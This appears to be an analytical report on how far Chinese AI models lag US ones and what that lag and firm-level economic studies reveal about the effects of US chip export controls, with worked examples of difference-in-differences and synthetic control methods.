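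The difference comes largely from what each index counts. Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand and gives 58% of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards ECI, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

scaling01 prefers ECI, reasonably enough for a question about general capability, but the five-month figure is softer than it looks. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 calculated one from preliminary results: 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's table of scores, GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, sits near the bottom of that interval and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, sits at the top. Uncertainty about K3's score alone therefore allows a lag of anywhere from about three months to seven.

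K3 was much further behind on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, used a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known weaknesses in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained the most serious kind of control in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

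In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier tests finished it in six and seven out of ten.

The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the scores are for versions that ordinary customers can't use. They also based K3's overall cyber rating on one benchmark. Neither point comes close to explaining a gap of 44 percentage points. Converting that gap into a lag in months requires older American models that score about the same as K3.

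### Newer estimates

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, makes that conversion for two earlier Chinese models. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps two American models made in April.

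A later estimate shows no sign of further narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, though that index uses different tests from the institute's.

For general capability, Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is a rough proxy for China's lag behind America, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure, which puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December.

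| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–25 | Chinese and US models, general | 7 months on average |
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6–10 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, general (ECI) | 4.4–5.3 months |
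| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models, general | 4 months on average |
| Barry, later in 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | About 3 months |

Raschka's figure is hard to reconcile with scaling01's forecast. In July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, in about March 2027. A model 93 days behind in December would match the frontier of early September, well past Mythos Preview. Either Moonshot beat the forecast by months or the two measures are inconsistent. Forecasts of a longer lag are still appearing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months as controls tighten.

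A rival can also be only a few months behind and still trail by a wide margin in capability. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. By the rough rule that every five points doubles the length of task a model can handle, an 8-point lead means handling tasks three times as long. The two measures probably differ because the lag is counted from when an American model first passes the Chinese one, regardless of the margin.

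The American frontier has since jumped again. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November.

### What distorts the lag

All these figures use release dates, but labs finish models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch. scaling01 thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models when K3 appeared, and that longer safety testing in American labs might hide another month of their lead. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so the measured lag is off only by the difference between the two countries' delays. If American labs start waiting longer, the measured lag will shrink without any extra progress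 in China.

Developers also tune models to well-known benchmarks and choose which results to publish. In DeepSeek's benchmark results, its V4 Pro was about as capable as American models two months older, though the company acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI, whose tests included private ones, put the lag at eight months. V4 scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79% on a public set of software problems, but they scored 44% and 60% on a private software test that CAISI had built.

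GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the same private test. CAISI is not a neutral party, though for V4 it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make Epoch AI's index understate the gap.

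Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set can't fairly measure the gap over the whole history of these models.

Secrecy about hardware makes it harder to explain the lag than to measure it. If a Chinese lab releases an excellent model without revealing which chips it used, nobody can tell from the benchmark score whether the lab found a good substitute or relied on leakage.

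A score also doesn't measure whether Chinese companies can run a model for many users. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia chips, including the B200 and B300, which Chinese firms can't freely buy. K3 is expensive to run, too. On long office tasks set by Artificial Analysis, it cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, although Axios described it as 40% cheaper.

Distillation may be the most serious distortion in judging chip controls. A lab that distils an American model gets some of the benefit of the compute used to train it, so the lab can stay only a few months behind even as its own chip supply falls steadily further behind that of American labs. Distillation can bring Chinese models close to the frontier but can't easily take them past it, which is a reason to distrust forecasts that China will overtake if they simply extrapolate a trend.

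Nobody has measured how much of Chinese AI progress comes from distillation. scaling01 proposes testing whether Chinese models are unusually weak on cyberattacks and weapons, since American labs block many answers on those subjects and models that learned by distillation should have learned less about them. K3's cyber results fit that prediction, though K3 might have had less training on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 goes against the prediction by CAISI's estimates, which match its cyber ability to a model from February 2026 and its overall ability to one from December 2025. It was therefore closer to the frontier in cyber, where distillation should have helped least. The American crackdown on distillation that began in 2026 may provide a better test, because if distillation has kept the Chinese lag small, an effective crackdown should make it grow.

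### What the lag implies about the controls

Even if the distortions are small and the lag really did fall from seven months in 2023–25 to four in 2026, denial could have slowed the rival's progress, had no effect on it or sped it up. The same is true for a lag of any size.

| Without the controls | Lag without them | Actual lag | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs buy all the chips they want and nearly catch up | 1 month | 4 months | Slowed by 3 months |
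| Chinese labs catch up at the same pace, mostly by copying | 4 months | 4 months | None |
| Chinese labs rely on imported chips and neglect efficiency | 7 months | 4 months | Sped up by 3 months |

A steady seven-month lag would be just as ambiguous, and a widening lag would not prove that the controls work. CFR suggests that the lag may be growing because American companies use AI to speed up developing their next models, and that could happen under any export policy.

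If Chinese labs would not have overtaken American ones without the controls, the controls can have added at most the whole of the present lag, which is four months on Epoch AI's 2026 average or eight on CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone who thinks the controls set Chinese models back by two years must therefore believe either that China would now be well ahead without them or that the published lags are badly wrong. The lag sets no similar limit on how far the controls could have backfired, because the figures don't rule out that China would have been two years behind without them.

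### Patents, papers, chips and users

The capability lag describes only a country's best models. Researchers also measure progress by patents, papers, chip output and the number of users served, and each of these measures can be biased in a predictable direction.

| Outcome | What it captures | What it misses | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | Quality of the best released models | Unreleased models, cost, number of copies a country can run | Understates harm if distillation is common |
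| Patents | Direction of research, in fine detail | Trade secrets, quality, whether anyone uses the invention | Mistakes induced innovation for backfire |
| Papers | Research topics and collaboration | Work that labs keep private | Overstates the progress of the more open country |
| Domestic chip output | Growth of substitutes | Lost imports, performance per chip, idle chips | Mistakes a replacement industry for a net gain |
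| Users served | Ability to deploy models widely | Demand, price, whose chips do the work | Depends on where the models run |

Patents suited the rare-earths study by Alfaro and colleagues, who wanted to know how scarcity had changed the direction of research, but patents are less suited to measuring AI progress. A lab's most valuable training methods are often secret, and patent offices usually publish applications only after 18 months, by which time labs have released several new generations of models. Papers appear sooner, but America's leading labs keep much of their best work private, so a rising Chinese share of the literature may partly reflect what American labs choose not to publish.

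Chip output is the measure closest to what the controls target, but a plain count can badly overstate the computing power gained. If a country makes 500,000 chips that each do a third of the work of the foreign chip they replace, it has gained the equivalent of about 167,000 foreign chips. It also needs enough memory, electricity and working software to use them fully.

The number of users served is the closest measure of deployment, which FDD says the controls were meant to delay. For open-weight models, though, high usage doesn't necessarily mean that the developer's country has much computing power. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. When an American host runs a Chinese model for its customers, the model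 runs on the host's chips. A Chinese model could therefore become the most popular in the world while its maker still lacked the chips to serve its own users.

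## Comparing firms and products that were controlled with those that were not

Economists can't compare China with an identical country that faced no controls, but they can compare its many thousands of firms, because US rules have hit some much harder than others. They use those differences to estimate how denial affects a firm. The best evidence that denial can backfire comes from this kind of research on goods that the United States restricted in 2007. Similar studies of the Entity List have found both increases and decreases in innovation.

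### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group:

Effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Here is an invented example, with patent applications per 100 firms per year.

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importers of controlled goods | 20 | 32 | +12 |
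| Importers of other goods | 15 | 21 | +6 |

Patenting rose by 12 among firms subject to the rule and by 6 among firms that were not, so the rule's estimated effect is 12 − 6 = 6 extra patents. A before-and-after comparison of only the firms subject to the rule would put the effect at 12.

This calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the rule, the treated group would have changed by as much as the untreated group did. The groups can start at different levels. If the importers of controlled goods would have gained 10 patents anyway, the rule's true effect was only +2, and if they would have gained 14, it was −2. The formula gives +6 in both cases.

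Researchers usually check that the two groups followed similar trends before the rule. That makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it, because something else may have started to affect one of the groups around when the rule took effect.

The method also assumes that the rule did not affect the untreated group. If it helped or hurt those firms too, subtracting their results removes part of the rule's effect.

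### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

In June 2007 BIS began requiring licences for certain goods when the American exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Small and medium-sized exporters struggled to work out which Chinese customers had military ties, and many firms avoided any sale that might be illegal.

The draft rule of July 2006 covered 77 product codes. After public comments and a review, BIS dropped 18 and kept 59. Liu and colleagues use the dropped products to find a comparison group. Their treated firms had imported at least one of the 59 controlled products before 2007. Their comparison firms had imported at least one of the 18 dropped products and none of the 59. The controlled goods include jet engines, computer-controlled lathes, lasers and optical fibre. The dropped goods include textile machinery, laboratory reagents and multimeters.

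The study follows about 10,000 firms up to 2013. Its regression does the same subtraction as the example above, but also adjusts for permanent differences between firms, events in each county in each year, and how fast firms were growing and how much research they did before 2007. It gives the following changes in treated firms relative to comparison firms.

| Outcome | Relative change |
|---|---|
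| Controlled goods imported from the United States, by value | −89.5% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

R&D and patenting followed similar paths in the two groups before 2007. They then diverged quickly, and the gap lasted until the data ended. Private firms account for the result, since the sample has too few state-owned firms to support much of a conclusion about them. Liu and colleagues also checked whether firms were just copying foreign inventions. Since 2008, Chinese law has barred patents on anything already known abroad, so they looked only at applications that officials later granted, and found a similar rise.

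The percentages make the effects look larger than they were because most of these firms reported no R&D. In an average year before 2007, 32% of them reported any R&D and 12% applied for a patent. The rule raised those shares by 3.6 and 2.8 percentage points. If the firms that took up R&D spent about as much as those already doing it, they account for roughly 70% of the estimated rise in spending. Percentage changes are also less reliable when so many firms start from zero. Liu and colleagues use a formula that behaves like a logarithm but accepts zeros, and its results can depend on whether R&D is recorded in yuan or in thousands of yuan. The changes in shares are safer evidence because they don't depend on the units.

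#### Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods

Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese firms that made the controlled kinds of goods and sold to the affected importers. These suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361%, but only from about 2 a year per 100 suppliers to about 9. Neither their total patenting nor their R&D spending changed significantly.

This is the study's most quoted number and one of its weakest. The tax invoices that show who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues identified suppliers in 2014 and traced those firms back to 2000. Suppose one firm developed a substitute for an American lathe in 2010, patented it and won an affected importer as a customer, while another tried and failed. The successful firm would count as a supplier throughout the period, while the other might not appear at all.

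China's general patent boom may have inflated the estimate. The treated suppliers are in the industries that make the controlled goods, and the comparison suppliers are in other industries. A boom in every kind of patent would therefore raise lathe patents much more among lathe makers than among textile machinery makers, even without a US rule.

#### How far the 2007 result can be trusted

BIS chose the 18 products to spare by judging each product first on its military usefulness, then on how much of it American firms exported, and then on whether China could buy it elsewhere. The products that stayed on the list were therefore more useful to China's armed forces. The Chinese government would have had good reason to encourage research on jet engines and precision lathes whatever the US did. If it increased its support for that research after 2007, the estimated effect of the US rule includes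 the results.

Two further tests by Liu and colleagues partly address this problem. In the first, they paired each treated firm with a comparison firm that had similar sales, staff, productivity and research history. The rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D was no longer statistically significant.

In the second test, Liu and colleagues used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the untreated firms and the earlier years so that the two groups match more closely before the rule. The estimates for R&D and related patents were fairly robust. The estimate for all patents fell by about half, from 0.096 to 0.047 on the study's scale, and was no longer statistically significant. They attributed the weaker significance to the method's need for firms with complete records, which cut the sample by almost two-thirds. A smaller sample makes an estimate less precise, but that alone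 doesn't explain why the estimate shrank.

Even taken at face value, the result shows induced innovation, not backfire. The affected importers are more like the French weavers who lost British yarn than the French cotton spinners who lost a competitor. They did more research, but they also had less capital and sold slightly less (though the fall in sales is only weakly significant), as one would expect if they were paying to replace what they could no longer buy. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity, and whether the controls were worth having overall.

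The setting also differs from today's because the rule covered a wide range of industrial goods, many of them available from Europe or Japan, and few importers depended on them as completely as an AI lab depends on chips. Even so, imports from all countries fell by more than half, so the affected firms faced a shortage. Cutting Chinese firms off from useful inputs probably made some of them do more research.

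### Firms on the Entity List

The 2007 rule denied certain goods to many importers, whereas the Entity List denies a named firm nearly everything covered by US export rules. BIS added no more than 25 Chinese firms to the list in any year before 2018 and has averaged 140 a year since. Here, "listed" means on the Entity List, not on a stock exchange.

In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), economists mostly at the World Bank, matched 182 listed firms from a worldwide patent database with unlisted firms in the same sector that had been patenting for about as long and at about the same rate. Firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019 later applied for 9.9% fewer patents than the matched firms. Giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often increased the difference to 14.0%.

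The loss came mainly from firms that had worked with American inventors. After listing, these firms had fewer American co-inventors on their patents and applied for fewer patents. Among firms with no such history, total patents and high-technology patents rose. Listing did less damage to firms with the largest stocks of patents and to those in sectors where China was already close to the American level.

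Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, report the opposite result. They compared listed and unlisted companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that listing raised patent applications by about 66%. That figure is a log-scale estimate of 0.66 read directly as a percentage, and an exact conversion gives 94%. R&D also rose as a share of revenue. The effects were larger in firms that faced more competition or higher costs, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that pressure made firms innovate.

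In a preliminary paper, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) also find more R&D and patents among listed firms, unlisted firms that had imported the same American products, and firms in the industries that supplied them.

Other outcomes look much worse for the listed firms. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*. On average over the five years after listing, revenue was 58% lower than if it had followed the trend of comparison firms, employment was 33% lower and total assets were 36% lower. The loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020, because the others had not been listed long enough.

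Listing had no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which indicates whether a firm can meet its debts. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing shrinks firms but on average does not put them out of business. Their sample was very unlikely to show otherwise, because it included only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing and so left out those that collapsed quickly. They acknowledge that this makes the solvency result unsurprising. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms had enough data.

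| Study | Treated firms | Comparison firms | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2007 rule) | Importers of 59 controlled products | Importers of 18 spared products | Patents +41%, R&D +49%, sales −3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms listed from 2013 to 2019 | Same sector and similar patent history | Patents −10%, or −14% weighted by citations |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 publicly traded companies | Other publicly traded companies outside finance | Patents +66% as reported, higher R&D share |
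| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed firms with accounts | Firms not yet listed, in industries with listed firms | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, solvency unchanged |

### Why the Entity List studies disagree

One possible technical explanation can be set aside. Because firms joined the list in different years, a simple regression compares some newly listed firms with already listed ones, which can distort the result. Cao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each repeated their analysis with methods designed to avoid this, and neither result changed much.

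#### The comparison group

The choice of comparison firms probably matters most. Zhang and colleagues compare 30 companies on the American list with all other non-financial companies on the stock market. Before listing, the 30 were larger and younger than the others and typically had about three times as many patents. The United States chose them for their strength in advanced technology, so they might have pulled away from the average Chinese company after 2018 under any American policy. The two groups followed similar trends in the three years before listing, but with so few listed companies, only a large difference would have been detectable.

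*Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about tariffs, but it includes US sanctions on a company among the possible causes of changes in its patenting. It also uses data on publicly traded companies. With no adjustment for industry, sanctioned companies increased their patenting by 0.26 more than others on a logarithmic scale. Comparing companies within the same industry reduced the difference to 0.20, and also adjusting for size and profitability reduced it to 0.17, which was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for R&D was negative but also not significant. Ma and colleagues suggest that the positive link with patenting may come from which companies the United States chose to sanction.

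In the same regressions, exposure to controls on particular products is associated with fewer patents, the opposite of the result for the 2007 rule. But the average number of controlled products a company imported rose only from 1.43 to 1.44 over the period, so this estimate depends on very few companies.

#### Which firms are in the sample

The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that listing hurts firms that worked with Americans and perhaps spurs the rest. A sample of 30 companies with few American partners could therefore show a rise in patents even while patents fell across listed firms as a whole.

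Samples of publicly traded companies also tend to leave out the worst-hit firms. Zhang and colleagues removed companies that the stock exchanges had flagged for repeated losses. This was sensible because such companies have abnormal accounts, but if being placed under controls pushed a company into losses, the study excluded one of the most important cases for measuring the controls' effect.

#### What counts as innovation

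Zhang and colleagues count patent applications without adjusting for quality, and a company under pressure can file many minor ones. In the study by Cao and colleagues, adjusting for citations makes the loss larger, as one would expect if quality fell along with quantity. But Cao and colleagues measure quality only for patents filed in the United States, in Europe or through the international system. A firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to pay for foreign patents, so part of the extra fall may reflect lost markets rather than worse research.

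But the choice of patent office doesn't explain why the two studies have opposite signs. The 9.9% fall includes inventions filed only in China, and Cao and colleagues count each invention once, no matter how many offices receive it.

The R&D results have a simpler problem, which is that Zhang and colleagues measure R&D as a share of revenue, and that share can rise even when R&D spending falls. If a company's revenue falls from 100 to 60 and its R&D spending from 10 to 9, the share rises from 10% to 15%. If revenue fell by as much as Albertson and colleagues estimate, the R&D share of a company that kept its R&D budget unchanged would more than double.

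#### Subsidies

The Chinese government may subsidize listed firms to make up for what they lose. This would help explain how a firm could sell less and still patent more. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that listing raises innovation partly through subsidies.

There is better evidence of such compensation from Russia. As Albertson and colleagues recount, the economist Dzhamilya Nigmatulina's paper, subtitled *How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, found that Western sanctions after 2014 cut targeted Russian firms' imports but increased their revenue and capital. Research on Russia attributes these increases partly to extra subsidies, contracts and loans from the state, which left other Russian firms with less credit.

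When a government subsidizes a firm because of a sanction, the subsidy is part of the sanction's effect on that firm. The sanction also affects firms that go without the money as a result, and they may be in the comparison group.

#### New affiliates

A listed firm can move some of its business to a new company that is not yet on the list. Suppose a group earns 100 through one firm, BIS lists that firm, and the group shifts half of the business to a new affiliate. The listed firm's revenue falls by 50%, but the group has lost nothing. Albertson and colleagues say they cannot systematically track such affiliates with their data, so their 58% estimate could greatly overstate the owners' losses. The absence of failed firms from the data biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which error is larger.

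Patents can move in the same way. Cao and colleagues include subsidiaries and affiliates that BIS names, but they could miss patents from a research unit set up later under a new name. BIS aimed its 2025 rule on affiliates, now suspended, at units like this.

Cao and colleagues' result deserves the most weight among the Entity List findings on innovation because they compare listed firms with similar firms in the same sector. Their result suggests a modest average loss. The fall in revenue seems too large for hidden affiliates to explain fully. Albertson and colleagues found it in every industry group they examined, and it appeared soonest in electronics and computers. A firm with falling revenue may still patent more for a few years, but without outside funding it has less and less money for research.

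### Suppliers and other countries

Controls also affect a listed company's suppliers and the firms that could replace those suppliers. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) traced links between American suppliers and Chinese customers on the Entity List and two smaller US lists. When the US added a customer to one of these lists, the supplier's share price fell about 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell, though their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. Over the next three years, they did not replace the lost customers with others in America or in friendly countries.

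The $130 billion is what investors expected the suppliers to lose, and it doesn't measure lost innovation. But Liu, Ruan and Zheng find that the patents of affected American suppliers became less valuable and were cited less. CSIS's study of thirty firms found no such harm, so the effect on American research remains unsettled.

American suppliers of listed Chinese firms also ended relationships with unlisted Chinese firms 50–75% more often than similar suppliers did, and formed 60–68% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that unlisted firms would pass restricted goods on to listed ones or would soon be listed themselves. An unlisted Chinese firm could therefore lose its American supplier because BIS had listed a different one. When researchers use such firms as the comparison group, they underestimate the harm to listed firms,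 since part of the harm has reached both groups.

The listed Chinese firms made up for some of the loss. They formed new links with Chinese suppliers, and the revenue of their existing suppliers outside the United States rose.

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measured this kind of substitution in *Throwing sand in the chips*. They studied four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023, using monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports of controlled products to China with exports that the controls did not cover. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. American exports of chipmaking equipment showed no significant change, while other countries' exports of this equipment rose by 66.2%, or about $11.5 billion a year.

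| Exports to China after US controls | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21% |
| Chipmaking equipment from the United States | No significant change |
| Chipmaking equipment from other countries, on average | +66% |
| Chipmaking equipment from the EU | +139% |
| Chipmaking equipment from Japan | +65% |

Taiwan was the exception, with lower exports of both chips and equipment. Other countries' chip exports to China rose at first, but the effect turned negative after about eight months. Their equipment exports showed a clear increase only after about eight months, and that increase persisted.

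Chinese buyers may have stockpiled some of the extra equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls in 2023, and Bonnet and colleagues think the buyers were reacting to the prospect of tighter rules. If they were buying early, imports should eventually drop, but the data end in August 2024, which may be too soon to show it. Customs categories are also too broad to separate the most advanced machines from older types that China could still buy freely.

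These figures complicate the evidence for induced innovation. If a Chinese chipmaker expands after a US control by filling a new factory with Dutch and Japanese machines, part of its growth comes from leakage, not from learning to do without foreign technology. Tighter controls by America's allies would then reduce growth that critics attribute to Chinese inventiveness.

### Why firm effects do not add up to a national effect

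Difference-in-differences measures the effect on controlled firms minus any effect on comparison firms. The effect on the country is the total across all firms, which can't be calculated from the difference between two groups. Suppose a country has 100 controlled firms and 900 others, and a study finds that each controlled firm gained 2 patents a year relative to the others. At least three different outcomes could produce this result.

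| What the controls caused | Change per controlled firm | Change per other firm | Study's estimate | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only controlled firms respond | +2 | 0 | +2 | +200 |
| Controlled firms take engineers and credit from the others | +1 | −1 | +2 | −800 |
| Suppliers and competitors start to innovate too | +4 | +2 | +2 | +2,200 |

The study's estimate is +2 in every row. That would accurately measure the difference between the groups, but it doesn't show whether the national effect is positive or negative.

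Economists call this the missing-intercept problem. In a regression, whatever affects all firms equally goes into a constant term (the intercept) or into adjustments for each year, which the researcher then ignores. In the regressions by Ma and colleagues, for example, the constant absorbs every economy-wide change in China between 2014–17 and 2018–21. That constant could include some of the most important effects of denial, such as a national programme of chip subsidies or a general loss of contact with foreign engineers.

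Evidence about unlisted firms would help to choose between the rows, but it conflicts. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted Chinese firms patented less after the United States listed leading firms in their technology field, and that their patenting fell only slightly less than the listed firms' did. Firms in fields that build on the listed firms' technology also patented less, while firms in the fields that the listed firms build on patented slightly more. Liu, Ruan and Zheng instead found gains among unlisted importers of the same products. Both results are tentative, because Cao and colleagues' groups for this test still differed in their earlier patenting after matching, and Liu, Ruan and Zheng's paper is preliminary.

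If Cao and colleagues are right about unlisted firms, the 9.9% estimate of listed firms' losses is probably too low, because some of the comparison firms were losing patents for the same reason. If Liu, Ruan and Zheng are right, studies that compare listed firms with their competitors miss part of the gain. Correcting for these errors could therefore support either side of the debate.

Researchers can estimate a national effect from a relative one by putting it into a model of the whole economy, as Alfaro and colleagues did for rare earths. Nobody has done this for the 2007 rule or the Entity List, and the answer would depend heavily on assumptions about how easily engineers, money and customers move between firms.

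### What firm comparisons can say about AI

The October 2022 controls raise a further difficulty because they apply to every buyer in China, which leaves no untreated group of Chinese AI labs. Researchers could compare labs that depend heavily on advanced chips with labs that depend on them less, but this would again estimate only the difference in effect between the two groups. If the controls set every Chinese lab back by six months, the comparison would show no effect.

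Most of the evidence also comes from before those controls. The 2007 study ends in 2013, and Cao and colleagues study firms that were put on the list by 2019. Albertson and colleagues use accounts that run to 2024, but they include only firms with three years of data after listing, so their results also mostly concern earlier listings.

The outcomes these studies measure are also a poor match for AI progress. BIS has listed AI companies, including the chip designer Cambricon and the software company 4Paradigm, but none of the studies measures how good a company's models are. Patent counts can even rise while AI progress slows. Suppose a lab loses access to Nvidia chips and assigns half its engineers to making its software run on Huawei's. The engineers may patent their solutions, which raises the lab's patent count, but its next model may still come out later and perform worse than if they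 had spent the year improving it.

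## Synthetic controls and comparisons with uncontrolled industries

Comparisons between firms miss any effect that reaches all of China at once. To measure such effects, researchers can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of untreated units, with weights chosen to match the treated unit's history before the policy. They can also compare industries within China, because the export controls hit some much harder than others.

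### Building a synthetic control

Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the synthetic control method in 2003 to estimate how much conflict had cost the economy of the Basque Country. Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller developed it further in 2010 with a study of California's tobacco control programme. Both studies had a single treated region, much as a study of technology denial would have a single treated country.

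The researcher first chooses a donor pool, the untreated units from which to build the average. With *J* donors, the synthetic control at date *t* is

Synthetic(*t*) = *w*₁ × *Y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂ × *Y*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ⱼ × *Y*ⱼ(*t*)

where *Y*₁ to *Y*ⱼ are the donors' outcomes. No weight can be negative, and the weights must sum to one. Among all the weights that obey these rules, the researcher picks those that make the following sum as small as possible:

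Sum, over all dates before the policy, of (*Y*(*t*) − Synthetic(*t*))²

Here *Y* is the treated unit's own outcome. After the policy starts, the weights stay fixed, and the estimated effect is whatever gap opens up:

Effect(*t*) = *Y*(*t*) − Synthetic(*t*)

The table works through this with invented technology scores for a country that faces denial from year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
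|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Donor B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Donor C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Synthetic control (75% A, 25% B) | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 31 |
| Treated country | 15 | 19 | 23 | 25 | 26 |
| Effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −5 |

The treated country's score kept rising after the denial began, from 23 to 26, but its synthetic control reached 31, so denial lowered the country's score by 5 points by year 5. Donor C had the closest scores of any donor but got no weight, because it wasn't growing and including it would have worsened the match.

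The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, which stops the researcher from extrapolating. The weighted average must fall within the donors' range, so a treated country that outscores every donor has no synthetic control that fits. A good fit can also be luck, especially over a period as short as three years. A match over thirty years is much better evidence that the country and its synthetic control would have continued together without the treatment.

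### Testing the gap with placebos

The treated unit will usually differ somewhat from its synthetic control even if the policy does nothing. To judge whether the gap is unusually large, the researcher treats each donor in turn as if the policy had applied to it, builds a synthetic control for it from the other donors, and measures the gap. If several donors have gaps as big as the treated unit's, the result is weak evidence that the policy had an effect. Researchers usually divide each synthetic control's error after the policy by its error before, so that they don't mistake a poor match from the start for a large effect.

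The p-value is then the treated unit's rank divided by the number of units:

p = (number of units with a gap at least as large as the treated unit's, counting itself) / (*J* + 1)

The treated unit can rank no higher than first, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*J* + 1), however large the effect.

| Donors | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

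With ten donor countries, the smallest p-value a placebo test can produce is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the study can't meet the usual 0.05 standard however large the effect of denial. Adding unsuitable countries would lower that minimum, but it would also make the placebos a worse guide to what normally happens in a country like the treated one.

### Synthetic difference-in-differences

Synthetic difference-in-differences requires the weighted donors to move in parallel with the treated unit, but not to match its level. It also weights the earlier years, favouring those that best predict the donors' later results. It then applies ordinary difference-in-differences, with the weighted donors as the untreated group.

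If every score for the treated country in the example were 50 points higher, the country would outscore all the donors in the first three years, and ordinary synthetic control would fail. With the same donor weights as before, synthetic difference-in-differences would subtract the constant 50 points and again give an estimated average loss of 3.5 points over years 4 and 5.

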